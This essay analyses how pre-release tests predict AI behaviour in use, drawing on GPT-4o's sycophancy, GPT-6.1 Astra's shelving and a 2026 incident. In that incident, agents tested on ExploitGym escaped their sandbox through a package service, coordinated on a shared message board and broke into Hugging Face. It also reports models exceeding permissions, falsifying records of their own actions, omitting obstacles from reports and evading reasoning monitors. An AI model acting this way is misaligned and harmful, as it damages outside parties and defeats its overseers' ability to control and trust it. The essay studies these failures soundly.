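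OpenAI's release process did not directly measure sycophancy, although the company knew about the problem. Its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI says it was also seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Excessive agreement can do more damage in such advice than in a response to a request for code.

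Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison says he considers OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison, 2025).

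The testers' unease is easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. Their unease is a good reason to wait if they feel it about one update in twenty, but weak evidence if they feel it about half. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such grounds even when the A/B results look good, and to make sycophancy tests part of the release process.

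### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a software flaw. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products, to find out the most the models could do. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents being tested broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

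The test environment was supposed to be closed. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could request software packages from an internal service that could fetch material from outside. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to send their own requests to the internet. They then found login details that other people had left exposed, and used some of them to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but because they all shared the package service, they could also leave messages for one another there.

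OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But their failures were not independent of one another, although the usual formulas for rare failures assume independence. One agent started the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. Some agents did things together that they could not have done alone, so even an accurate failure rate for isolated agents would have predicted the group's behaviour poorly.

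The stable background condition failed most clearly, because OpenAI had assumed an isolation that did not hold. The target was also too narrow to capture the danger. An ExploitGym score measures only whether an agent solved its task, so an agent can score zero while attacking another company.

Faults in the test made the behaviour more likely. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and at least some of those are impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning allowances also joined the board more often, and some of the allowances were far larger than those OpenAI offers customers.

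The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had built no such check. If the investigators are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

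### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had evidence of this kind of behaviour two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
| By 26 May | Other agents succeed; an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
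| 5 July | After the package service crashes, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it; they rebuild it and block the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents get out by another route |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says that leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July. Simply predicting that the agents would repeat what they had done the month before would have given a better forecast than assuming that the environment was closed.

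OpenAI's review of the training records also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the model earned reward for some of them. These rewards are a plausible cause of the behaviour, but the evidence is a trend within one run, and OpenAI hasn't reported training a second model without them to see whether it behaves better.

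The evidence about the environment is stronger because OpenAI varied it in an experiment. In preliminary tests with ExploitGym tasks, giving a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products cut its tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" fall this far, so the figure may be a best case. In the weighted sum for incidence, adding the instructions and software changes $E$ but not the inputs. The July failure rate therefore does not apply to ChatGPT. Likewise, a test with all the product's safeguards on would have been little help in estimating the risk to OpenAI's own research systems, where the safeguards were off.

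### A test built from the incident

OpenAI then wrote a new evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, but doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards.

The two models ranked the other way round in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack it had no permission for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs it did so after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and it warns that the model may have acted differently because it recognised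 a simulation.

Both tests concern staying within scope, but a developer would conclude from the first alone that the problem had gone away, and from the second alone that it had grown more than fourfold. OpenAI may have trained Astra against situations like the one at Hugging Face, which could explain its perfect score on the test modelled on that incident. Neither score alone is a reliable estimate of how often Astra exceeds its permissions in ordinary work.

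### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Its reasons came from internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which were not named (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

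The same model was also better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. The research model in the July incident was also unusually persistent, though neither case separates persistence from other possible causes.

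The tests changed the decision about releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can now check the forecast implied by that decision. The model might have deceived thousands of users, or its faults might have shown up mainly in unusual test scenarios. There is no rate of misbehaviour in ChatGPT to compare with its test results, and no one can say whether any of the three conditions failed. Courts have the same difficulty with bail, because they learn whether released defendants reoffend but not what the detained ones would have done.

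Missing outcomes also distort the data a predictor would learn from. If OpenAI's tests are good, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have added a clear case of bad scores followed by bad behaviour. When a developer shelves its worst-scoring models, the remaining models have fairly similar scores, and even a good test will correlate only weakly with their behaviour in use.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the delay as time to establish stronger safeguards. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*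 (2026).

This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a worse result on reporting does not automatically stop a release. However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improves on GPT-6.1 Astra. Since GPT-6.2 has users, unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could count how often it fails to report obstacles in real work and compare that rate with the test result. This would at least show whether this kind of test predicts this kind of fault.

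### Counting incidents without counting releases

A single incident shows that a failure is possible, and a detailed report can explain how it happened. The developer can then count how often the same behaviour occurs, as OpenAI now does with calculator hacking. Incident reports don't show how often testing works, because that depends on how many models passed the same tests and then behaved well, and developers seldom publish reports about uneventful releases.

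GPT-4o is one of the few cases where the number of releases is roughly known. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the other four caused no comparable trouble, the review process missed a serious fault in one release out of five. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, which is too wide to conclude either that the tests are worthless or that this episode was a freak event.

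The number of published incidents depends on more than the number of failures. If $F$ failures occur, a developer notices a share $d$ of them, and it discloses a share $s$ of those it notices, the expected number of reports is

$$R = F \, d \, s$$

If a developer notices a quarter of 20 failures and discloses 40% of those it notices, it will report two. If better monitoring lets it notice three quarters, it will report six, even though its models have become no worse.

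Both shares have probably been changing. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they regained access to the internet. On 20 September, monitoring flagged an agent of another model 15 minutes after it got past a network restriction during training, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has also been reviewing what its newer models did in testing, and has said that it may find more incidents. Some of the rise in reports during 2026 may therefore be due to closer scrutiny.

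What developers disclose depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove any non-public information. The researchers had six days on its premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they analysed mostly with AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

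The opposite error is to take a period with few reports as evidence that models have become safer. One of the investigators, in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If later models share that ability, $d$ could fall, and so could the number of reports, even if failures became more common.
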